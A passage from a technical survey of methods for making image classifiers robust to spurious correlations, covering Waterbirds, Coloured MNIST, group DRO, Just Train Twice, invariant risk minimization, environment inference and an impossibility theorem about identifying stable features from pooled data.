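| Training | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
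| Standard | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Group DRO, full length | 68.5% | 88.2% |

Group DRO's lead disappeared once both networks had a well-fitted last layer, which suggests that it had not produced a better representation of birds. Across the image and text datasets that Izmailov and colleagues tested, no method beat standard training by more than one or two points after the last layer was retrained. They conclude that group DRO succeeds largely by giving better weights to features that standard training also learns.

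Waterbirds alone would be weak evidence for this, because the networks had already learned from ImageNet. One that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features. But group DRO's advantage also mostly disappeared on their other datasets, where training improved the representations more.

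Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, so reweighting that layer cannot recover them. They instead fitted the new classifier to features selected from all the layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### The background is still in the representation

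Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a last layer to predict the background instead of the bird. With the representation from standard training, this layer was about 91% accurate in its worst group. Retraining the last layer to recognise birds doesn't change the representation, so a classifier can be about 91% accurate on birds in its worst group even when the background can be predicted equally well from the same representation.

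Such a representation is not marginally invariant. If it had the same distribution for both backgrounds, a classifier that called 91% of water scenes "water" would also call 91% of land scenes "water". It is not class-conditionally invariant either. Each group combines a bird class with a background, so the same argument applies within each bird class.

**Group robustness therefore does not require an invariant representation.** A classifier can have good accuracy in every group even if its representation encodes the background, provided that the last layer gives the background little weight.

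Lower decodability doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy either, as results on CelebA show. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour, and in many of them sex became harder to predict from the representation during training. Yet in their comparison of methods, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 44.0%.

Leaving the background in carries a risk, since a later change to the last layer can bring the problem back. This probably happened to the network trained with group DRO for the full length. Its features were good enough for 88.2% accuracy, but it reached only 68.5% with its own last layer. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that networks may start giving more weight to spurious features late in training. Anyone who adapts such a network to a new task with skewed data could run into the same problem.

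### Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need someone to say which pictures are in the rare groups. Liu and colleagues guess this from a network's mistakes. Their method, Just Train Twice, has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early. On Waterbirds they stopped after 60 passes through the data.
2. Collect the training pictures that it misclassifies. They call this the error set, E.
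3. Put λ copies of each of these pictures into the training data, and one copy of every other picture. On Waterbirds λ was 100.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data.

This amounts to minimizing

λ Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over pictures in E + Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over all other pictures

Suppose there are 100 pictures, 95 with matching backgrounds and 5 without, and the early network predicts from the background alone, so it gets those 5 wrong. If λ is 19, the 5 pictures count as 5 × 19 = 95, as much as the other 95 together. Predicting from the background is now right for only half of the weighted total, so the new network has to learn something about the birds to do better.

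The real error set was messier. Liu and colleagues used the group labels, which the method itself never sees during training, to check what was in it. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. From these and their other figures one can reconstruct its approximate composition and the effect of λ = 100:

| Group | Pictures in error set | Share of total weight before | Share after |
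|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 22% | 48% |

A rule that follows the background classifies 95% of the data correctly under the original weights, but only about 61% under the new weights. More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which this rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the early network got them wrong because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the data. Removing these pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But replacing each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only from 86.7% to 86%, so the method apparently depends on how many pictures come from each group, not on which ones.

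Worst-group accuracy was high when the early network trained for 40 to 60 passes and lower when it trained for much less or more. If it trains for too long, it fits all the pictures, so there are no mistakes left to collect.

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) combines this idea with last-layer retraining. The developer trains a network in the standard way, then retrains only its last layer on a reweighting set, giving more weight to pictures that the network predicts poorly. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the weight of a picture is proportional to

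β_y × exp(−γ p)

Here β_y is one divided by the number of pictures with label y, which gives the two classes equal total weight before any adjustment for difficulty, and γ sets how much extra weight difficult pictures get. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. With γ = 4.4, a picture with p = 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as a picture from the same class with p = 0.95. At this setting, the paper reports that the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, fairly close to the ideal of 25% each.

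*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) further reduces the number of labels needed. One variant of its method retrains the last layer on pictures that the network and an earlier version of it classify differently. This variant performed nearly as well as retraining with group labels, but used no group labels and under 3% of the class labels in the held-out data. The paper leaves open why retraining on held-out data helps.

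### Labels that enter through the validation set

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its stopping time and λ by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. The method did much worse without this tuning. Automatic feature reweighting is also described as working without group annotations "during training", but its γ must still be chosen.

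This dependence can be severe. Learning from Failure is an older method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the one being improved. Liu and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, but 44.1% when they chose them by average accuracy. A developer without group labels might have ended up with a worse classifier than standard training would have given.

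Even the results for standard training can depend on group labels. The 72.6% comes from a network whose settings Liu and colleagues chose by worst-group validation accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues obtained 60.0% with default settings and 63.7% after a search that used group labels.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, object to calling such methods label-free. Yet their own comparison lists standard training, at 72.6%, as using no group labels, and that figure appears to be the same tuned result. They also point out that most of these methods assume every group has at least a few training examples, which is another dependence on group information and one that no choice of settings can remove.

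The experiment to test this used photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects, and the task was to name the object's shape. The training data included every shape and every colour, but only some combinations, perhaps red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes. The test weighted all combinations equally.

| Colours per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | Standard training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Tsirigotis and colleagues' method |
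|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

The share in the second column is the accuracy of a classifier that gets every combination seen in training right and every new one wrong. Standard training, group DRO and Just Train Twice all stayed close to it. This makes sense, because weighting a group more heavily has no effect if it has no training pictures. Group labels did not help group DRO, because the missing groups had no pictures to label.

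### A substitute for the missing labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues start with a network trained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without any labels. The network might learn, for example, to recognise that two altered versions of a photograph come from the same original. They then freeze the network and fit a simple linear classifier to its outputs to predict the label. They hope that such a limited classifier will rely on the spurious feature, so that they can use its predictions in place of the missing group labels.

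Finally, they train a second classifier with a correction called logit adjustment. The version with true group labels is easier to follow. If z is the background, training uses

p(y | x, z) ∝ exp(h(x)_y + log p(y | z))

Here h(x)_y is the network's own score for label y, and p(y | z) is how common that label is on background z in the training data. In Waterbirds, landbirds are about 62 times as common as waterbirds on land. For a waterbird on land, the correction favours "landbird" by log 62, or about 4.1, so the network's own score for "waterbird" must exceed its score for "landbird" by more than that to classify the picture correctly during training. Because the correction already accounts for the link between label and background, learning that link lowers the training loss less. At test time, the classifier drops the correction and uses only h(x).

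Tsirigotis and colleagues also use the simple classifier to choose settings. They divide the validation pictures into cells by true label and the simple classifier's predicted label, then select the model that does best in its worst cell. On Waterbirds this gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% without group labels for either training or validation, about the same as Just Train Twice with validation group labels.

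The researchers attribute the large gains on missing combinations to a different source, self-supervised pretraining. The guessed group labels were poor on the robotic-arm photographs, since replacing them with true ones improved results a lot. The approach also depends on the simple classifier making the right kind of mistake. If the bird were easier to recognise than the background, the classifier's predictions might reveal little about the background. Methods that infer environments from a first model's behaviour rely on a similar assumption.

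### Results from 2026

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for rare groups after training has finished, so there is no need to stop training at the right moment. Kumar assumes that a network classifies most pictures by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions one by one. Memorised predictions should change more easily when a picture is altered, so Kumar blurs every training picture and notes which predictions change.

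They changed for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only for 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 pictures, of which 169 were in a rare group. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network with all four sets appearing equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with true group labels reached 85.8%, so the blur test achieved about four fifths of the gain from true labels.

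This result from a very simple test is promising, but it comes from one dataset, one training run and one amount of blur. Blurring also suits Waterbirds unusually well, because it removes a bird's fine detail but keeps the colours and broad shapes of a forest or lake. It might work less well for a spurious feature that is small and sharp, like the metal marker on an X-ray.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, make new pictures instead of reusing old ones. They sort the training pictures into clusters of similar images, then adapt an image generator to produce more pictures like those in each cluster. They add more new training pictures for rare clusters. They also generate a validation set with equal numbers of pictures from each group of similar clusters, and retrain the last layer on it. They report 89.5% worst-group accuracy without any group labels, compared with 73.2% for standard training.

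| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy | Standard training in the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | All pictures | Yes | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining (Izmailov and colleagues) | Last layer only | Yes | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | None | Yes | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Logit adjustment (Tsirigotis and colleagues) | None | None | 86.1% | 72.6% |
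| Blur test (Kumar) | None | None | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Generated pictures (Luo and colleagues) | None | None | 89.5% | 73.2% |

On Waterbirds, a developer can now reach nearly the same worst-group accuracy without group labels as with them, but confirming this requires group labels.

### Why published figures disagree

Results for standard training in the table range from 57.3% to 73.2%, although most of these researchers used the same type of network. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies: it is 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues, 90.7% in Izmailov and colleagues, and 84.8% in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024). Different settings, stopping times and ways of choosing between models probably explain much of this variation. Chance also matters, since the rarest group has only 56 training pictures. For standard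 training, Luo and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. It is therefore safer to compare a method with the baseline in the same paper than with a figure from another paper.

Average accuracy can appear to rise or fall for the same classifiers, depending on how the groups are weighted. Kumar reports that it rose from 85.8% to 88.9% with the blur test and to 92.3% with true labels. These are plain averages over the test set, where half of the birds are on the "wrong" background. If Kumar's results are weighted by each group's share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, average accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.0% with the blur test and to 95.3% with true labels.

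Bell and colleagues study a different kind of disagreement, which arises between datasets. Looking at published results, they found that the best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose that a good benchmark should meet three conditions:

- Standard training should do much worse in some groups than in others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
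- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty.

To measure the difficulty that a spurious correlation causes, they train one network in the standard way and another with each picture weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. To compute their measure, K, they divide the probability that the reweighted network gives to the correct labels in the worst group by the probability that the standard network gives them, then take the logarithm of the result. If K is high, discouraging use of the spurious feature helps a lot. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation is a major difficulty in Waterbirds and apparently not in NICO++. It isn't surprising, then, that different methods work best on the two datasets.

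Waterbirds meets all three conditions, and Bell and colleagues consider it one of the more valid benchmarks. But a good score on it is evidence only that a method will work on similar problems. They advise developers to compute K for their own data and choose a method that does well on the benchmark with the closest value. On six of the eight datasets in their tests, this beat choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. But computing K requires group labels, so the advice is of little use to developers who have none.

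### Is the background irrelevant?

All these methods treat the background as something the classifier should not use, but it would be a helpful cue if the training proportions also held where people used the classifier. Ducks are more common on lakes than in forests, and birdwatchers routinely take habitat and location into account, especially when a bird is far away or partly hidden. Based on Liu and colleagues' comparison, a classifier with standard training would make about 27 mistakes in 1,000 pictures with the training proportions, and one trained with group DRO would make about 65. That loss of accuracy is considerable, though some of it may come from group DRO's strong penalty and not from ignoring the background.

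Waterbirds can't show how useful habitat is for identifying birds in nature, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure themselves. They also chose a test set in which the background gives no information about the type of bird. Tsirigotis and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that every combination of label and attribute is equally common in the test data. This would be an odd assumption for a real survey of birds.

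Izmailov and colleagues want a classifier to ignore some correlated attributes but not others. On Waterbirds, they want it to ignore the background, because relying on it hurts some groups. They also study a collection of satellite images in which the task is to identify the type of building or land use. The groups there are regions of the world, and only about 2% of the training images show Africa. They don't want to remove the classifier's reliance on the region, only to make it work well in regions with few images. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each region raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 41.6%, although part of this gain may have come from using more recent images.

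A bird classifier could also use habitat without learning a fixed rule about it. Logit adjustment keeps the network's score separate from the correction for the background, so a developer can drop the correction, as Tsirigotis and colleagues do, or replace it with one that suits the place where the classifier will be used. Suppose a blurry bird looks three times as likely to be a waterbird as a landbird, judging by the bird alone. If both kinds are equally common on every background, the probability that it is a waterbird is 75%. With the frequencies in the Waterbirds training set, the probability is about 95% on water and 5% on land.

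The answer of 5% is right on average if those frequencies hold, but it is too low for exceptions such as ducks that nest in woodland. A survey of these ducks would miss many of them if its classifier treated trees as strong evidence against a duck, even if that classifier made fewer mistakes overall. For a general catalogue of holiday photographs, using the trees this way might be sensible.

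## Coloured digits with exchanged roles: why the data alone cannot say which feature to remove

Whether a bird classifier should use habitat depends partly on whether the link between birds and habitats will last, and a single set of photographs can't show whether it will. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show why in *ZIN*, using coloured digits. They describe two processes that produce exactly the same training data, but a classifier should rely on a digit's shape under one process and on its colour under the other.

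### One dataset, two histories

The digits come from MNIST, a large collection of handwritten numerals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a test called Coloured MNIST. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, and every digit is either red or green. Each picture therefore has a label and two two-valued features, shape and colour. A feature "matches" the label if a rule based on that feature alone predicts the label correctly.

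Suppose the pictures come from two sources of equal size, A and B. In the stable-shape process, the label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both sources, and the colour then matches the label with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. In the stable-colour process, the label matches the colour with probability 0.85 in both sources, and the shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B.

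To check that these give the same data, start with stable shape. Averaged over the two sources, the colour matches the label with probability (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. It depends on the shape only through the label, so the probabilities multiply:

- shape and colour both match: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only the shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only the colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

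With stable colour, the shape matches with an average probability of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, and the same four products result. In 10,000 pictures, the expected numbers are:

| What matches the label | Stable shape, source A | Stable shape, source B | Stable colour, source A | Stable colour, source B | Total under either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
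| Only shape | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Only colour | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

If nobody has recorded the sources, a developer sees only the totals in the last column, and these are identical.

However, the right feature to use differs between the two cases. Lin and colleagues test each classifier on a new source where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. If shape is stable, a shape-only classifier will be 75% accurate there and a colour-only classifier 10%. If colour is stable, the shape-only classifier will be 10% accurate and the colour-only classifier 85%.

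### Invariant risk minimization

A developer who knows which source each example came from can compare the sources. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that researchers usually destroy this information by shuffling their data. MNIST's creators, for instance, mixed digits by different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, which hid the features that stayed the same across writers.

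Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Let Φ be the part of the network that computes the representation, w the final classifier, and R_e the average loss in environment e. The aim is to

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over all environments e, provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in each e

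For the usual losses, this means that a given value of the representation must predict the label equally well everywhere:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e′] for all values h and environments e and e′

IRM uses a different kind of invariance from methods that restrict the distribution of the representation. Red and green digits are equally common in both sources, and so are low and high digits, so a marginally invariant representation could keep either feature. IRM instead compares how the features relate to the label. When shape is the stable feature, a red digit has its usual label with probability 0.8 in source A and 0.9 in source B, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both.

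Testing every representation in this way would require training a separate classifier for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at the number 1, let Φ produce the final score, and add a penalty for any environment where multiplying all the scores by a slightly different number would reduce the loss:

minimize Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

A classifier that uses only colour and is always 85% confident is overconfident in source A and underconfident in source B, so it incurs a penalty in both. A classifier that uses only shape and is always 75% confident incurs no penalty. But the colour classifier has the lower loss, about 0.85 compared with 1.12 when summed over the two sources. The shape classifier therefore has the lower combined loss and penalty only if the penalty weight λ, which the developer chooses, is above about 19.

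IRM can fail even when the environments are known. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that the proof that IRM works assumes linear data and many environments. They also cite a careful comparison on image tasks in which IRM did not consistently beat standard training. In the coloured-digit tests in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the version with the slope penalty failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature.

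IRM can also reject a feature that a developer would want to keep. In the earlier X-ray example, the same shadow on the lung implied a much higher risk of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If the two hospitals were treated as the environments, the shadow would violate IRM's condition just as the metal marker does.

### Inferring the environments from mistakes

Creager and colleagues propose a method for developers who don't know the environments. It is called environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) and has three steps:

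1. Train a reference classifier in the standard way.
2. Keep this classifier fixed and divide the training pictures between two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible. (The algorithm gives each picture a probability of belonging to each environment.)
3. Train a new classifier on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

On the coloured digits, standard training produces a classifier that mostly follows colour, because colour matches the label more often than shape does. Creager and colleagues prove that for a classifier relying only on the spurious feature, the most revealing division puts the pictures where that feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Here, the two environments contain 8,500 and 1,500 pictures. Colour matches the label for every picture in the larger environment and none in the smaller, while shape matches it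 for 75% of the pictures in each (6,375 and 1,125). The new classifier therefore learns to use shape.

The same approach helped on the Waterbirds photographs, where EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. It worked better there with a reference classifier that had not finished training, probably because networks learn the background early.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) also make use of mistakes. They train a biased network alongside the one they want to improve. The biased network uses a modified loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the standard loss, this multiplies a picture's influence on training by p^q, which shifts training towards pictures the biased network already classifies easily. With q = 0.7, a picture with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of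 its usual influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%.

The other network gives each picture the weight

W = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + other network's loss)

Losses of 2 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.8, while losses of 0.1 and 0.5 give about 0.17, so pictures that the biased network gets wrong count for more. On another coloured version of MNIST, in which 99.5% of the training digits had the usual colour for their number, this weighting raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on test pictures where colour and number were unrelated. Group DRO, using group labels, reached 59.7%.

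### The test with exchanged roles

Lin and colleagues built datasets according to both processes and trained the same methods on each. The stable-shape dataset is ordinary Coloured MNIST.

| Method | Knows the environments | Stable shape: training accuracy | Stable shape: test accuracy | Stable colour: training accuracy | Stable colour: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the stable feature only | No | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
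| Standard training | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL did as well as IRM when shape was the stable feature, but very badly when colour was. Its training accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, so the failure could not be seen from it. This is expected from the arithmetic. Because the pooled data were statistically the same and only the test data differed, EIIL divided the pooled data in much the same way and learned to use shape both times.

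Standard training and Learning from Failure both relied mainly on colour, so they did well only when colour was stable. Somewhat surprisingly, Learning from Failure didn't switch to shape on ordinary Coloured MNIST. The noisy labels may partly explain this, since even a perfect shape classifier would misclassify a quarter of the examples that the biased network got wrong.

Creager and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own method. They varied how often the shape matched the label in training, while colour matched it 85% of the time on average. EIIL beat IRM when the shape matched less than 80% of the time. It failed when the shape matched more than 90% of the time, because the reference classifier then relied on shape and EIIL learned to avoid using it. The method worked well throughout when they supplied a reference classifier based on colour, but this requires the developer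 to know beforehand that colour is the problem.

### The impossibility theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Their theorem starts from these assumptions:

- The label depends on some stable features and on independent noise. ("Stable" here means that the features are direct causes of the label.)
- The input combines stable and spurious features without losing information about either.
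- The learner sees inputs and labels from several environments pooled together, with nothing to indicate which environment each example came from.

Then, provided the probabilities meet a technical condition, there is another process that generates the same distribution of inputs and labels but in which at least one feature that was spurious in the original process is stable.

The proof relies on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in more than one order:

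P(shape, colour, label) = P(shape) × P(label | shape) × P(colour | label, shape)

P(shape, colour, label) = P(colour) × P(label | colour) × P(shape | label, colour)

Each line also describes a way to generate the data. In the second, a coin toss sets the colour, and the label then matches the colour with probability 0.85. The shape is drawn last, with the frequency that the data show for that label and colour. The result has the original distribution, but now the colour determines the label's probability. Lin and colleagues do the same for features with any number of values, and if there are several stable features, they exchange only one.

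The theorem concerns the whole distribution rather than a finite sample, so neither more pictures of the same kind nor a larger network helps. The general proof matches only the pooled distribution and doesn't construct the separate environments, but the digits show that suitable environments can exist too.

The theorem allows one history to be more believable than the other. In Waterbirds, nobody would take seriously a history in which the forest behind a duck determined its species, but we judge this from what we know about ducks. Any method that finds the stable feature in pooled data must likewise use some information or assumption from outside that data.

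### Which feature a network adopts

Methods that learn from a first network's mistakes depend on that network learning the spurious feature, or at least learning it first. Nam and colleagues tested when this happens by exchanging the roles of colour and number in their coloured digits. The two features agreed in 99% of the training pictures and were unrelated in the test pictures. The networks learned colour in both tasks, but this greatly reduced accuracy only when the task was to recognise the number. Accuracy on that task was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. When the task was to recognise the colour, accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100%.

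Nam and colleagues found the same with photographs of objects to which they had added effects such as blur or noise. The effect interfered with learning the object, but the reverse was hardly true. They conclude that a correlated feature does damage only if it is easier to learn than the intended one.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses one such case mathematically. The label depends on whether two bits of the input are equal or different (the XOR function), so neither bit predicts the label on its own. A third bit matches the label in most training examples, so the network can use it alone. The paper proves that the network learns this third bit first, and exponentially fast.

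What happens afterwards depends on how many exceptions there are. If the share of examples where the third bit is misleading shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of input bits, d, grows, accuracy approaches zero on those examples and 100% on the rest. This happens even with enough training data to learn the two-bit rule if the third bit were absent. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the rule, although some of its units kept using the third bit. That case has no full proof yet, only an analysis of a single idealised unit.

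This supports the assumption that networks learn the spurious feature first, which underlies methods such as Just Train Twice, in a setting where the spurious feature is also the simple one. In the stable-colour digits, the simple feature is the one to keep.

### An assumption stated openly

Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state explicitly the inductive biases their methods depend on. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, try to do this for graphs, which are networks of connected points such as the atoms in a molecule. They prove a similar impossibility result and add two assumptions. The first is that the link between each spurious part and the label varies between at least two environments. The second is that the stable part is either consistently more closely related to the label than the spurious part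 is, or consistently less.

Chen and colleagues write that the consistency assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it doesn't appear to do so alone. Colour matches the label more often than shape in all four columns of the table above, so both processes satisfy the assumption. Chen and colleagues' method distinguishes them by also requiring an "assistant" model to follow the spurious part. The method then looks for whatever remains stable between the examples the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong. For the digits, a developer would still have to choose whether the assistant follows colour or shape.

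Their assumptions are still useful, because a chemist can judge whether they are reasonable. The chemist may know that a molecule's scaffold predicts the label only because of how people collected the data. Without such knowledge, generating artificial environments can make matters worse. Chen and colleagues consider methods that create new training examples by exchanging parts between graphs. If such a method treats the spurious part as the stable one, it keeps the spurious part with its label and shuffles the stable part, which destroys the relationship that the classifier should have learned.

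### Time, place and other auxiliary variables

Records often include a date, a location or another auxiliary variable that gives some information about the environment. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such a variable, Z, to divide the data into proposed environments. It fits a separate classifier in each one and measures how much better these do than a single shared classifier. ZIN searches for the division that makes this advantage largest, while training the representation to make it small. If the advantage is penalised heavily enough, the representation keeps a feature only if no division by Z changes that feature's relationship with the label.

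For this to identify the stable features, Z must meet two conditions. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest loss possible when predicting Y from X, and ρ(Z) for a division into environments based on Z:

H(Y | stable features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | stable features) for every ρ

H(Y | spurious feature, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | spurious feature) for some ρ, for each spurious feature

So Z must add no information about the label once the stable features are known, but it must reveal changes in every spurious feature. Lin and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that these conditions are sufficient when the method selects from a list of features, and that the method fails if either condition is not met. They don't prove this for the general neural networks that most image classifiers use.

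The conditions rule out using the label itself or a unique number for each example as Z, because either would allow a division that makes even the stable features look unstable. In the X-ray data, the hospital also fails the first condition, because the rate of pneumonia differed so much between hospitals.

ZIN's results depended heavily on which variables Lin and colleagues supplied. For one task, recognising smiles, they chose CelebA photographs in which smiling was correlated with sex. They did not give ZIN the sex labels, but gave it other attributes, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. In the worst test environment, standard training and ZIN with one attribute were both 47.6% accurate. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with environments based on sex reached 75.0%.

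In another task, the classifier learned to identify types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and then had to do so in Africa. Standard training was 58.3% accurate there, ZIN with location was 66.1% accurate, and ZIN with climate variables 62.5%. Lin and colleagues explain the difference by the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict what grows in a place. (EIIL, which used neither, was 64.8% accurate, so its assumption apparently suited this task.)

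An auxiliary variable need not identify the environment perfectly. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a source label that is only a noisy guide to the true environment. The paper studies how to choose which examples to send to annotators, and notes that this is hard because stable and spurious features look equally useful before an example is labelled. But as Chen and colleagues argue against ZIN, a developer can't verify the conditions on an auxiliary variable without making more assumptions. The first condition refers to the stable features, which the developer is still trying to find.

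### Two classifiers that disagree

Another option is to learn both rules and then ask which is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis, which needs labelled training data and some unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the classifier.

DivDis trains one network with two or more "heads", each of which makes its own predictions from a shared representation. Every head must fit the training labels. On the unlabelled data, the heads must also make predictions that are as close as possible to statistically independent, so the method penalizes their mutual information:

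I(Ŷ₁; Ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) × log [ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂)) ]

Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. The two heads' answers would then have high mutual information. An optional further penalty stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

The developer then asks annotators to label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. A person could instead inspect which part of the picture each head uses, which would also add information from outside the data.

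Very few test labels would be needed to tell which feature is stable in the coloured digits. Say one head follows shape, the other follows colour, and someone labels a single test picture on which they disagree. If shape is stable, the shape head alone is right for 67.5% of test pictures and the colour head alone for 2.5%, so the label matches the shape head with probability 67.5/70, or about 96%. If colour is stable, the label matches the colour head with probability 76.5/78, or about 98%. Labelling more pictures from the pooled training data would never show which feature is stable.

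Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appeared on its matching background, so a rule based on the background classified the whole training set correctly. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Training two ordinary networks separately and choosing between them with the same labels gave only 36.0%, since both tended to learn the background. DivDis with 4 labels from the new data also did better than two alternatives with 128, including last-layer retraining.

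It is less reliable when several features matter or the unlabelled data are unsuitable. On the ordinary CelebA task, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% when its settings were chosen without group labels. Just Train Twice reached 40.6% under the same condition and 81.1% when its settings were chosen with group labels.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a variant that trains its classifiers one after another. In a simplified setting, this variant finds the right classifier only if the spurious and stable features agree in exactly half of the unlabelled examples. This is because independent predictions agree half the time when there are two equally common classes. If shape and colour agreed in 70% of the unlabelled digits, a shape classifier and a colour classifier would agree too often, and the penalty would push at least one of them towards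 some other rule.

### Varied environments, and the cost of finding the answer

Recording which environment each example came from helps only if the rate at which colour or shape matches the label differs between environments. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in every environment and shape 75% of the time, both features would look stable, however many environments there were. Two environments with colour rates of 80% and 90% would be more informative than a hundred with identical rates.

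Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for data that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) model. They measure environment diversity by a number γ, which is large if the typical values of the spurious features, given the stable ones, differ a lot between environments. Suppose that there are d dimensions in total, k of them stable, and |E| environments. Then the number of examples needed from each environment grows in proportion to

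k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples required, and |E| cancels out. Using more environments of the same diversity therefore does not reduce this total, but doubling γ cuts it to a quarter.

The number of environments still matters because the formula assumes that all the spurious features vary enough, and a large γ may come from a single one that varies a lot while the others stay constant. Zhou and colleagues' general condition for sufficient variation requires at least d − k + 1 environments, though fewer can suffice if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

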